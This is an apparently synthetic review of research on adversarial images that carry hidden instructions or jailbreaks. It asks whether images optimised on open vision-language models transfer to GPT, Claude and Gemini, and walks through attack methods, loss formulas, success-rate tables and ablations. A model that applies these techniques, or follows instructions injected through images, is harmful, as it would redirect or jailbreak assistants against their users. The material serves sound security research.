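# Do adversarial images that carry instructions transfer between vision-language models and to commercial systems?

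## What is an instruction-carrying adversarial image, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An instruction-carrying adversarial image is a picture whose pixels an attacker has changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a vision-language model (VLM) behaves as though it had been given an instruction. VLMs, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, take images and text as input and answer in text. To make such an image, the attacker normally needs an open model, one whose weights (the numbers fixed in training) are public, because the method requires calculating how each pixel affects the answer. The makers of the most widely used assistants keep their weights secret. An image transfers if it is made on an open model and also works on a closed one.

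Suppose a job applicant emails a CV with a photograph, and a recruiter gives the photograph to a chatbot and asks what it shows. The applicant has altered the pixels so that the chatbot recommends a certain website or, for the rest of the conversation, follows a rule the recruiter never gave it. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of attack and lists CV photographs, marketing emails and web pages as ways to deliver the image. Because the user unknowingly gives the chatbot the image, the attacker never has to use the chatbot or see the conversation, and cutting the chatbot off from the internet does not protect it.

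### The parts of a vision-language model

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). It is often a CLIP-type network, trained on captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The connector converts these vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) writes the resulting input as [p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ], where each p is an image vector after the connector and each e represents a token (a word or piece of a word) in the user's text. The language model processes the whole sequence with the same layers and produces its answer one token at a time. The pixels can therefore influence everything the model writes, including the parts that do not describe the picture.

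The connector can be very small. Krojer and colleagues built nine VLMs by joining three vision encoders to three language models, training only a three-layer connector for each pair. An automatic judge gave their captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B, a finished open model. Developers typically load a ready-made encoder and train a new connector for each language model, according to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026). Two VLMs may therefore have identical encoders but differ in how the encoder's output reaches the language model. Some connectors also compress that output. The one in BLIP-2, an early open model, passes on only 32 vectors for a whole image, as Liu and Lao note in *VisInject* (2026). An attacker can target the encoder's vectors or the language model's final words, and the choice greatly affects transfer.

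Early-fusion models don't use a separate encoder. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for designs that map text and images into one shared space from the start. In Chameleon, an open model of this type, a tokenizer converts an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, each drawn from a fixed codebook of 8,192 entries (*MoMa*, 2024). A change to the pixels can therefore affect the answer only if it changes at least one token. An and colleagues find that encoder-based designs, such as Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4, are still the dominant approach to understanding images.

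### The perturbation budget

An attacker who wants the alteration to go unnoticed has to limit it. The perturbation budget is the most that any pixel value may change, up or down, as a fraction of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. With a budget of 16/255, a pixel value of 120 may become anything from 104 to 136. In symbols, the limit is ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the altered image and ε is the budget. The ∞ means that only the largest single change counts, however many values change.

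Even this small fraction leaves the attacker a lot of room. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the attacker can change each one independently. With up to 33 permitted settings for each value, the number of images within the budget has more than 228,000 digits. The optimisation searches these images for one that looks nearly unchanged to a person but has a very different effect on the model.

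### Injections, jailbreaks and written text

Whether an attacker must limit the changes to an image depends on who else will see it. In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in data that the model processes, and the instruction overrides what the user asked for. The user is the victim, so the image should look normal to them. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to answer a request that it should refuse. The user has nobody to deceive, so they can submit an image that looks like coloured static. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) treats images with no limit on the changes as the most relevant case for jailbreaks.

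Much of the evidence on transfer comes from jailbreak experiments. It is relevant to injection because both kinds of image are made the same way: the attacker picks a text and adjusts the pixels until the open model is likely to produce it. That text can be a compliant reply to a forbidden request or a line of advertising. Bailey and colleagues used a single algorithm for both purposes. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, describe their own objective as common in research on attacking VLMs and cite Bailey's work among others. If a jailbreak image stops working when the model changes, an injection image made in the same way probably will too. The exact success rates do not carry over, though, because a jailbreak has to overcome the victim model's training to refuse, which a harmless-looking injection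 may never trigger. Jailbreaks can also be scored more leniently, since many different answers can count as help with a forbidden request, while an injected web address with one wrong letter is useless to the attacker.

An attacker can also write the instruction on the picture, a method called rendered-text injection that needs no pixel optimisation or open model. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) includes an overlay reading "Answer: REAL", meant to sway models that judge whether a picture is authentic, and uses random words such as "piano basket" as a control. If such an overlay works on several models, it is probably because they can all read, so its success is weak evidence about whether optimised pixels transfer. Models could not always be assumed to read text in images, since plain written instructions had no effect on two open models that Bagdasaryan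 and colleagues tested in 2023.

*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off for attackers. Visible text gives them fine control over the model's answer, but people can read it too. Hidden perturbations are stealthier but give little precision. The paper defines an attack that would offer both control and stealth. The altered image x′ must stay within the budget, and for every prompt p that a user might type, the model's output must contain, imply or carry out the attacker's command. This is an ideal, since an experiment can only try a sample of prompts.

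### Three outcomes, and the meaning of transfer

Studies of these images define success differently, which accounts for some of their disagreement about transfer. The loosest standard is disruption, which counts any change in the model's answer as success. In an example from Liu and Lao, a model that should output "a dog in a field" instead outputs "a collage of incoherent text fragments", so the attacker has spoiled the answer without communicating anything.

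Redirection means that the model describes or acts on content the attacker chose. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered a photograph of the Apollo 11 moon landing, within a budget of 8/255, so that its vectors moved towards those of the phrase "fake news". When asked whether the event was real, ChatGPT replied that the image was fake and looked altered or synthetic. Zhang and colleagues do not class this as an injection or a jailbreak, because the model breaks no rule and overrides no request. It tries to answer the user's question but misperceives the image. The attacker controls the gist of the answer but not its wording.

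Payload delivery, the strictest standard, requires the model to output the attacker's exact words or take a specific action, such as calling an email tool. In one of Liu and Lao's cases, the image was a screenshot of Python code, and the question asked for all the text in it. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B transcribed the unaltered screenshot correctly. When given the altered one, it described a web browser and printed the placeholder web address that Liu and Lao had chosen in advance.

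Transfer means success on a victim model that played no part in optimising an image. The last case does not qualify, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B was one of the models on which Liu and Lao optimised the image. Researchers call such a model a surrogate. Even an image that controls eight models has not transferred if the attacker optimised it on all eight. Schaeffer and colleagues use a separate term, universality, for success across many different prompts. An image can control one model whatever the user asks and have no effect on any other.

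A claim of transfer also has to specify which outcome transferred. The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of trials that count as successes under a study's own scoring rule, which may require anything from a changed answer to an exact copy of a sentence. Jailbreaks don't fit neatly into the three outcomes because they are scored on whether the answer helps with a forbidden request, so their success rates need to be read separately.

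### The first attacks, on open models

In July 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues published demonstrations on LLaVA and PandaGPT, two open models built around the same language model. Besides written text, they had tried adjusting an image until its vectors matched those of a written instruction. This also failed, because the image encoder and language model were trained separately and no image came close enough to the text. They succeeded by using the whole model to adjust the image. They fixed a target text, calculated how each pixel value affected the probability of each successive token in it, and changed the pixels step by step to raise that probability. Since an attacker cannot know what the user will ask, they used plausible queries, such as a request to describe the image.

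To make the control last, Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed the image so that the model would state the attacker's instruction in its first reply. Chatbot software feeds earlier replies back in with every new question, so the instruction stayed in the model's input and the model kept following it. In one dialogue LLaVA talked like a pirate, and in another it followed an instruction to mention cows while still answering correctly about the picture. These were individual examples without success rates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not limit how much the pixels could change, and an attentive user could have read the instruction in the first reply. They also assumed access to the victim model's weights, so the attack did not need to transfer.

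Bailey and colleagues supplied measurements two months later. They attacked a version of LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model. For the exact-sentence attack, they optimised each image over 52,000 user instructions and tested it on 1,000 others, counting a success only when the model's entire output matched the target sentence. They also tried to jailbreak the model, to make it copy the user's message into an email command, and to make it answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

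| Budget | Exact sentence | Email command | Jailbreak | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

Raising the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 4/255 changes the image too little to notice, but the attack goes from never working to nearly always working. The false belief was much harder to plant, although that column is based on only 20 test questions. An unaltered photograph scored 4% on the jailbreak test and zero on the others. It is therefore quite feasible for an attacker who has a model's weights to deliver a payload with a small perturbation.

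Bailey and colleagues optimised exact-sentence images on LLaVA and tested them on BLIP-2, then did the reverse, and neither test produced a single success. They next tried an ensemble attack, which optimises one image on several surrogate models at once. The image optimised on LLaVA and InstructBLIP produced the target sentence in 99.8% of trials on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but in 0% on BLIP-2, which was held out of the optimisation. This was despite choosing, from runs with different settings, the one that came closest to working on BLIP-2. Sharing a vision encoder was apparently not enough for transfer either, because Schaeffer and colleagues list EVA-CLIP as the encoder for both InstructBLIP and BLIP-2.

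Bailey and colleagues did see a small effect. The loss on BLIP-2, which measures how unlikely the model is to produce the target sentence, fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If that figure is an average per token, as is usual, the typical probability of the right next token rose from under 1% to between 2% and 5%. At those probabilities, a sentence of a dozen tokens would still appear less than once in a trillion attempts. The researchers took the lower loss as a sign that a larger ensemble might succeed where two models had not.

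The experiment used only three models and one kind of target, so it could not settle whether such images transfer. Earlier the same year, the teams of Zhao and of Dong had made images that fooled models they had not optimised on. Bailey and colleagues attributed the difference to the images' purpose. The other teams had changed the data in a picture, meaning what it appeared to show, while Bailey's team was trying to hide instructions in it and saw no simple way to extend the earlier methods to that task.

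## How are images optimised on open models to work on a model the attacker cannot inspect?

An attacker who cannot inspect the victim model has to optimise the image on open models and hope that the effect transfers. Researchers optimise for one of two goals. In output-level optimisation, the attacker changes the image to make a complete open VLM more likely to produce a chosen text. In encoder-level optimisation, the attacker ignores the language model and changes the image until open vision encoders give it nearly the same vectors as a chosen target. Zhao's team matched vectors and produced images that transferred, while the later images from Bailey and colleagues, optimised at the output level, did not.

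Matching vectors also requires a much smaller part of a model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses all of BLIP-2 as the surrogate for output-level attacks but only a CLIP vision encoder for vector matching.

### Raising the probability of a text

Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer a question q with a text made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. With several surrogate VLMs, numbered by k, the attacker looks for the image x′ within the perturbation budget that minimises

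L(x′) = − Σₖ Σₜ log Pₖ(yₜ | x′, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Pₖ is the probability that surrogate k assigns to the next token of the target text, given the image, the question and the target tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1. The total is therefore small only if every surrogate assigns a high probability to every target token.

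The attacker lowers L in small steps, using its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel value would raise or lower L. The attacker also moves any pixel value that has left the budget back within it. Encoder-level attacks use the same procedure with a different formula.

L depends on the surrogate's vision encoder, connector and language model, and even on how its software formats a conversation. The optimisation can exploit a peculiarity in any of these that the victim model may not share.

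### Matching vectors

For encoder-level optimisation the attacker picks a target image and maximises

S(x′) = Σᵢ cos(Eᵢ(x′), Eᵢ(x_target)),

where Eᵢ(x) is the vector that encoder i gives to image x. Cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), measures whether two vectors point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

This formula is a substitute for the attacker's real goal, which is to make the victim model give a chosen answer. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first defines success as an answer identical to a target text, then calls that requirement intractable and matches image vectors instead. *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Pang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same substitution because an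 attacker cannot compute gradients through a closed model. The substitution gives the attacker less control over the answer, since S does not specify its wording. If the attack works, the victim describes the image as if it were the target picture, but in its own words.

The target can also be a sentence, because CLIP gives a caption and its picture similar vectors. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) tried both sentence and image targets with a method called AttackVLM. They took the sentences from a collection of photo captions and used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a target image from each one.

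With one CLIP encoder as the surrogate, photographs optimised towards the sentence reached a similarity to it of 0.57, compared with 0.30 for those optimised towards the drawing. The drawing itself scored only 0.31, so the photographs that scored 0.57 had probably been fitted to quirks of that encoder. The order was reversed on the victim models. MiniGPT-4's answers had a similarity to the target sentence of 0.417 for unaltered photographs, 0.443 for those optimised towards the sentence and 0.522 for those optimised towards the drawing. Zhao and colleagues attributed the reversal to overfitting, and most later methods have used images as targets.

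### Why several surrogates should help

A small example shows what adding up the encoders does. Take an image with only two pixel values, and let a and b be the changes to them, each between −1 and 1. Two encoders turn the image into two-dimensional vectors. Both give the original image the vector (1, 0) and the target image the vector (0, 1), so the similarity starts at zero. The encoders respond to changes as follows:

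- Encoder 1 gives the altered image the vector (1, 0.4a + 0.5b).
- Encoder 2 gives it the vector (1, 0.4a − 0.5b).

Raising a brings the image closer to the target on both encoders. Raising b helps on encoder 1 and hurts on encoder 2.

| Change to the image | Similarity on encoder 1 | Similarity on encoder 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.67 | −0.10 | 0.57 |
| a = 1, b = −1 | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
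| a = 1, b = 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

An attacker with only encoder 1 would choose a = 1 and b = 1, which would move the image further from the target on encoder 2. An attacker who maximises the sum would choose a = 1 and b = 0. The effects of b cancel out in the sum, leaving the change that moves the image closer to the target on both encoders.

In a real image, most pixel values have some effects that encoders share and some that are specific to each encoder. Optimising on more surrogate encoders averages out the specific effects, so the attacker more often changes a pixel in a direction that an unseen encoder also responds to. Adding surrogates helps only if the unseen encoder responds to some of the shared effects. The same reasoning applies to output-level optimisation, but there even ensembles of eight VLMs have failed to produce transfer.

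### The first transfers

Zhao and colleagues tested AttackVLM with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They asked each victim model what the image showed and used CLIP's text encoders to measure how similar the answer was to the target sentence. They then refined each image by adding many small random changes, sending each version to the victim model, and noting which changes brought the answer closer to the target. Averaging these results estimates the gradient, which an attacker cannot compute directly on a closed model. Each estimate took 100 queries.

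| Victim | Unaltered photograph | Transferred image | Transferred image refined with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

These figures measure similarity, not success rate, and an answer unrelated to the target scores about 0.4. Transfer alone had a strong effect on UniDiffuser, a moderate one on MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, and almost none on Img2Prompt and LLaVA, where nearly all of the effect came from the queries. All the victim models were open, but the researchers treated them as closed.

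Later in 2023, according to Li and colleagues, Dong's team optimised images on several surrogate models while randomly altering the images' frequency spectrum, and reached a 22% success rate on Google's Bard.

*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) trained a network F to generate perturbations, so an attacker can make each new image by running F once instead of optimising it separately. F takes the CLIP vector E(x) of any target image x and produces a perturbation δ = F(E(x)). Adding δ to an unrelated image r should produce nearly the same CLIP vector as the target, so that E(r + δ) ≈ E(x). The training needs no labels, because every image in the collection can serve as a target, so the team could use LAION-400M, a very large set of images from the web.

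The team trained AnyAttack's network on a single CLIP encoder, then refined it with or without additional surrogate models. The additional models raised the attack's score from 17.5% to 44.8% on a test of judging how a sentence relates to a picture. They also raised its average score from 17.3 to 33.7 on matching pictures with captions, though the victim in that test was only a larger CLIP encoder. The team also reported transfer to Gemini, Claude, Copilot and GPT. When Li and colleagues tested AnyAttack with a budget of 16/255, it succeeded on 42% of images with GPT-4o, 48% with Gemini 2.0 and 23% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under a lenient scoring rule.

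### Random crops

Li and colleagues first studied images that had failed. The perturbations were close to uniform noise and showed little trace of the target. The commercial models often detected that something was wrong and gave vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Such descriptions made up between 6% and 76% of the answers to failed images, depending on the attack and the model.

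Their own method, M-Attack, adds one operation to encoder-level optimisation. At each step, the attacker cuts a random rectangle out of the altered image, enlarges it to full size and compares the crop's vector with the target's. Because any region may be compared with the target, details of the target build up across the picture, especially in the centre, where the crops overlap. Cropping also changes how the pixels line up with the encoder's grid at each step. An effect that persists through all these changes on the surrogate is more likely to work on a different encoder, or after a commercial service resizes the upload.

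The ablations, in which the team removed or replaced parts of the method, support this. Without cropping, the altered images matched the target most closely on the surrogates but did worst on the commercial models, the same overfitting that Zhao and colleagues had seen with target sentences. Cropping the altered image was essential, but also cropping the target made little difference. Rotating or shifting the image, which also removes part of it, worked fairly well in place of cropping, but random colour changes did not. The crops had to be fairly large. With small ones, success on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 57%.

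M-Attack optimises on three CLIP encoders, and its success fell by about 40% when it used only one. Li and colleagues also removed each encoder in turn. Without the encoder that divides images into the smallest patches, success fell from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini 2.0. Without the one that uses the largest patches, success barely changed on those two models but fell from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The surrogates an attacker needs evidently depend on the victim model, and an attacker who cannot test that model cannot tell which ones to use.

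With the full method and a budget of 16/255, the team reported success on 95% of 100 images with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% with o1 (an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering), 78% with Gemini 2.0 and 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With half the budget, the rates were 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude.

The scoring rule flatters these numbers. The victim described both the altered image and the target image, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.3 counted as a success. The judge's instructions reserved scores from 0.3 to 0.5 for descriptions with the same general theme that were "related but not highly similar". Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 images with several thresholds:

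| Similarity required | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

They also labelled the 100 target images with keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's description matched at least one keyword for 82% of the altered images and all of them for 13%. The attacker can usually make GPT-4o describe something related to the target, but seldom the whole scene.

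### Matching patches as well as whole images

The earlier methods compared one summary vector per image or crop. CLIP-type encoders also produce a vector for each small patch, and two images can have similar summary vectors but different patch vectors. The language model in a VLM generally receives a sequence of image vectors, so an attack that matches the target image's patch vectors should affect more of the information the victim model uses.

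*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a method called FOA-Attack. Patch vectors are numerous and repetitive, so the attacker first groups those of each image into a few clusters and keeps the centres. The attacker then decides which clusters in the altered image should imitate which clusters in the target. Let Cₐᵦ be the mismatch between cluster a of the altered image and cluster b of the target, equal to one minus their cosine similarity. The attacker finds the weights πₐᵦ that minimise the total mismatch, Σ Cₐᵦ πₐᵦ, while giving every cluster its full share of the weight. This is called an optimal transport problem, after the task of moving goods from warehouses to shops as cheaply as possible. Finally, the attacker changes the pixels to reduce both this total and the mismatch between the summary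 vectors.

FOA-Attack also adjusts the weight of each surrogate encoder during the optimisation. It lowers the weight of any encoder on which the image is quickly approaching the target, so that the easy encoders do not dominate.

Jia and colleagues kept M-Attack's three encoders and budget but required a similarity above 0.5. They tested 1,000 images:

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 |
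|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, best single encoder for GPT | 39.7% | 42.4% | 28.9% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| AnyAttack | 8.2% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| M-Attack | 60.3% | 60.8% | 44.8% | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| FOA-Attack | 75.1% | 77.3% | 53.4% | 11.9% | 15.8% |

The M-Attack row almost exactly matches Li and colleagues' figures at the same threshold, so that result is solid. The AttackVLM row is harder to believe, because Li and colleagues measured 2% on GPT-4o with the same encoder and budget, under the more lenient rule. The two teams must have implemented AttackVLM differently, so it is unclear how much of M-Attack's lead over it comes from the crops and the ensemble.

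In FOA-Attack's ablations, success on GPT-4o was 81% for the full method, 76% without patch matching, 78% without summary matching and 79% with fixed weights. These differences could be chance, because the ablations used only 100 images. The method also makes a second attempt with more clusters if the first one fails, and much of its advantage over M-Attack in this test came from that retry. With a single attempt, it scored 76% on GPT-4o and 12% on Claude 3.5, compared with 73% and 10% for M-Attack.

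A follow-up, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence because it fixed the number of clusters and ran the ablations on six commercial models, with 100 image pairs for each. The full method succeeded in 85.5% of cases on average. Without patch matching the rate was 69.2%, so the patches do seem to matter. Removing a new set of input transformations, random changes to brightness and colour balance, had about the same effect, lowering the rate to 67.5%. Li and colleagues had found colour changes a poor replacement for crops, but here they were added to other processing.

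Weighting the surrogates made less difference. Equal weights gave 80.0% and random weights 81.7%, so at least part of the 5.5-point gain over equal weights may be noise. The follow-up also proves that optimal transport improves transfer more than matching all clusters equally, assuming that bringing corresponding clusters together on the surrogate also moves the victim towards the target. Nobody can check that assumption on a closed model, so the ablations are the main evidence for the claim.

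### Keeping the victim out of the optimisation

These success rates are evidence about transfer only if the attacker did not use the victim to make the image. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) counts the queries the attacker sends to the victim while making the image, excluding the final test. It calls an attack with no such queries pure transfer and an attack with any query-assisted. *Chain of Attack* (2024) notes that attacks with queries can count as "grey-box" rather than black-box, because the attacker extracts information from the victim.

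Both kinds of attack are realistic, since anyone can send images to a commercial assistant. But a query-assisted image may work because the attacker fitted it to the victim's replies, in which case its success is little evidence of what models have in common. In Zhao and colleagues' table, only the column for transferred images is evidence of transfer, which excludes the 0.791 for Img2Prompt with queries.

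Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy covered parts of a photograph, observed how a model's descriptions changed, and concentrated the perturbation on the regions that affected the descriptions most. They tested this attack with descriptions from an open model, which required no queries to the victim model, and with descriptions from the victim itself, which took 121 queries per image. On three commercial models, querying the victim raised the success rate by only four to six percentage points, so transfer accounted for most of the success.

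Jia and colleagues write that FOA-Attack increases the number of clusters if the attack fails, but they don't specify which model has to fail. If it is the victim, each second attempt depends on the victim's reply to the first, so the results are not quite pure transfer.

Researchers can also tune a method's settings using results from the victim model, even if they don't use its replies to optimise any single image. Li and colleagues chose a different step size for Claude 3.5 because it raised success from 26% to 29%. Jia and colleagues chose the main settings of their 2026 method by comparing success rates on the commercial models they were attacking. An attacker with no access to the victim model would have to guess these settings and might do somewhat worse.

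The surrogate and victim can also use the same type of vision encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* optimises images on the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14, and two of its victims, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use that type of encoder. If the weights are the same, the attacker already knows the part of the victim that processes the image, and success shows only that the image still works with a connector and language model that were not used to optimise it. The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose their vision encoders, so outsiders cannot tell how closely those encoders resemble the surrogates.

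## Do images optimised through a whole model work on other models?

Output-level optimisation can make a surrogate model produce almost any text, but the resulting images have rarely worked on other models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran the most thorough test, using more than 40 open VLMs to look for jailbreak images that transfer between models. They had good reason to expect success, because other researchers had jailbroken closed language models with odd strings of text optimised on open ones, and altered pictures have long fooled image classifiers that the attacker could not inspect.

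Most of these models belong to Prismatic, a collection of VLMs that share training code but differ in their vision encoders, language models and training data. The team built 18 more by joining each of six language models to three different vision components, which let them compare models that shared one part but not another.

The team used the standard output-level loss, summed over many harmful requests, each paired with a reply that complied. The optimisation started from random noise or a photograph and could change the image without limit, because the team set no perturbation budget.

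Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rated the victim models' answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and the team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100%. A score of 50% therefore means the average rating was in the middle of the scale, not that half the attacks worked.

The team first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on within about 500 steps, whether or not the language model had undergone safety training. The images had little or no effect on other models. Transfer was no better between models that shared a vision encoder or a language model, and changing the starting image or the set of requests didn't improve it.

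After images optimised on two models failed to transfer, Bailey and colleagues suspected that a larger ensemble might work. Schaeffer and colleagues tried three ensembles of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models it was optimised on, even for requests not used in the optimisation, but none of the models outside its ensemble.

Attacking eight models also took about as many steps as attacking one. Adding surrogates is supposed to rule out changes that suit only some of them, but here it seems to have ruled out very little. The team tentatively suggests that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. The number of ways to choose 20 tokens from a large vocabulary for a text attack has about 100 digits, while the number of possible 512 by 512 pixel colour images has about 1.9 million digits. With so many possible images, the optimisation may easily find one that exploits the quirks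 of all eight surrogates at once.

### How similar the models have to be

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested models similar enough that transfer should be easier. They took four Prismatic models that started with the same CLIP encoder, language model and untrained connector. All four were trained on the same set of instructions about images, and three were also trained on one or two further datasets. An image optimised on the first model raised the average score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, well short of the 87.5% it reached on the first model itself.

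Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. The team optimised an image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tested it on copies saved later in training. The effect was strongest on copies saved after 1.25 and 1.5 passes and weaker after two. After three passes the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

Later work found the same fragility. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that images which jailbreak an open model often fail once a developer has fully fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular use). It proposes randomly changing the open model's vision encoder during the optimisation, so that the image has to work on many slightly different versions. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of the open model LLaVA-1.5 directly and found that a shift of only 0.0002 could stop a jailbreak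 image from working.

One small difference in training blocked transfer completely. Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model (two stages), while others train both together from the start (one stage). An image optimised on a one-stage model did not transfer to its two-stage counterpart, although both started from identical parts. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage in effect gives the connector a different starting point. They infer that the way image vectors enter the language model is critical to transfer.

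In the last experiment, the team chose one of nine closely related models as the victim and optimised the image on one, two or all eight of the others as surrogates. Transfer improved with more surrogates, and with eight the scores came close to the maximum. The two-stage model was again the exception, as even an image optimised on all eight surrogates had no effect on it.

Ensembles can therefore work if their members closely resemble the victim. This is of little use against a commercial assistant, because an attacker would need several near-copies of a secret model. A company's private version of an open model is more vulnerable, because the original and other versions of it may be public.

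Despite their failure, Schaeffer and colleagues "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist". They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods.

### Was the test fair?

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the Prismatic models were simply hard to attack with anything optimised on other models, using text instead of images. The team optimised a jailbreaking string on two Prismatic models at a time and tested it on 14 others. Success on individual models ranged from zero to 100%, and was often higher when the target shared a language model with one of the two used for optimisation. Text attacks therefore transfer between these models even though image attacks do not, which the team attributes to VLMs representing images internally in different ways. Two researchers worked on both this study and the earlier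 one, but Gupta and colleagues also cite independent work by Rando's team, which found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between versions of the early-fusion model Chameleon.

Niu's team had earlier reported the opposite, that images optimised on three versions of MiniGPT-4 jailbroke four other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that the images were responsible. Niu's team counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could count, and did not measure how often the four models complied without an attack. The success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues saw across their own models with no attack. When they gave LLaVA one of the published example requests without any image, it wrote almost the same harmful answer.

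Lin and colleagues also did not report how often the target models complied without an attack, which makes their results hard to interpret. They optimised images on LLaVA-1.5 with a budget of 32/255 and tried up to 100 of them for each request, counting a success if any one worked. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the standard attack succeeded on 35% of requests with LLaVA-1.6, 26% with InstructBLIP and 30% with Idefics3. These rates seem to contradict the earlier failure, but *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaVA-1.6 complied with 21% of AdvBench requests without an attack. Making up to 100 attempts per request could raise that figure considerably even if the images had no effect.

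Repeated attempts account for part of the success. On a different set of 100 requests, starting from a plain grey image, the standard attack succeeded on 26% to 53% of requests across the three models with one image, and on 64% to 85% when it could use 100 images. Both teams also used the HarmBench classifier, a program that labels answers as harmful or not. Schaeffer and colleagues had tried that classifier and dropped it because it often disagreed with their own judgement.

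### UltraBreak

If images fail to transfer because the optimisation has too much freedom, restricting it should help. Cui and colleagues' method, UltraBreak, restricts the optimisation and uses one surrogate model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to produce a single image meant to work for any harmful request.

UltraBreak restricts the image in two ways. At each step it moves, rotates and rescales the image on a blank background, so a pattern survives only if it works in many positions. It also adds a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth shapes over fine speckle.

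The third change is to the loss. The usual loss rewards only the exact next token of the target text, even if another token would lead to an equally compliant answer. UltraBreak compares meanings instead:

L(x′) = Σₜ [1 − cos(μₜ, eₜ)].

Here μₜ is the average of the vectors of all tokens in the model's vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each at position t, and eₜ is a weighted mix of the vectors of the target's current and later tokens. An answer can therefore lower the loss by coming closer to the target's meaning, even in different words. Cui and colleagues found that this loss changes more smoothly as the image changes, so the optimisation is less likely to get stuck.

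The attack also adds text to the user's request, telling the model to begin its answer with a set phrase. Schaeffer and colleagues had used plain requests. The added text could jailbreak a weak model by itself, so Cui and colleagues also tested it without the image. Their success rates on AdvBench were:

| Model | Plain request | Added text, no image | Added text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
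| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
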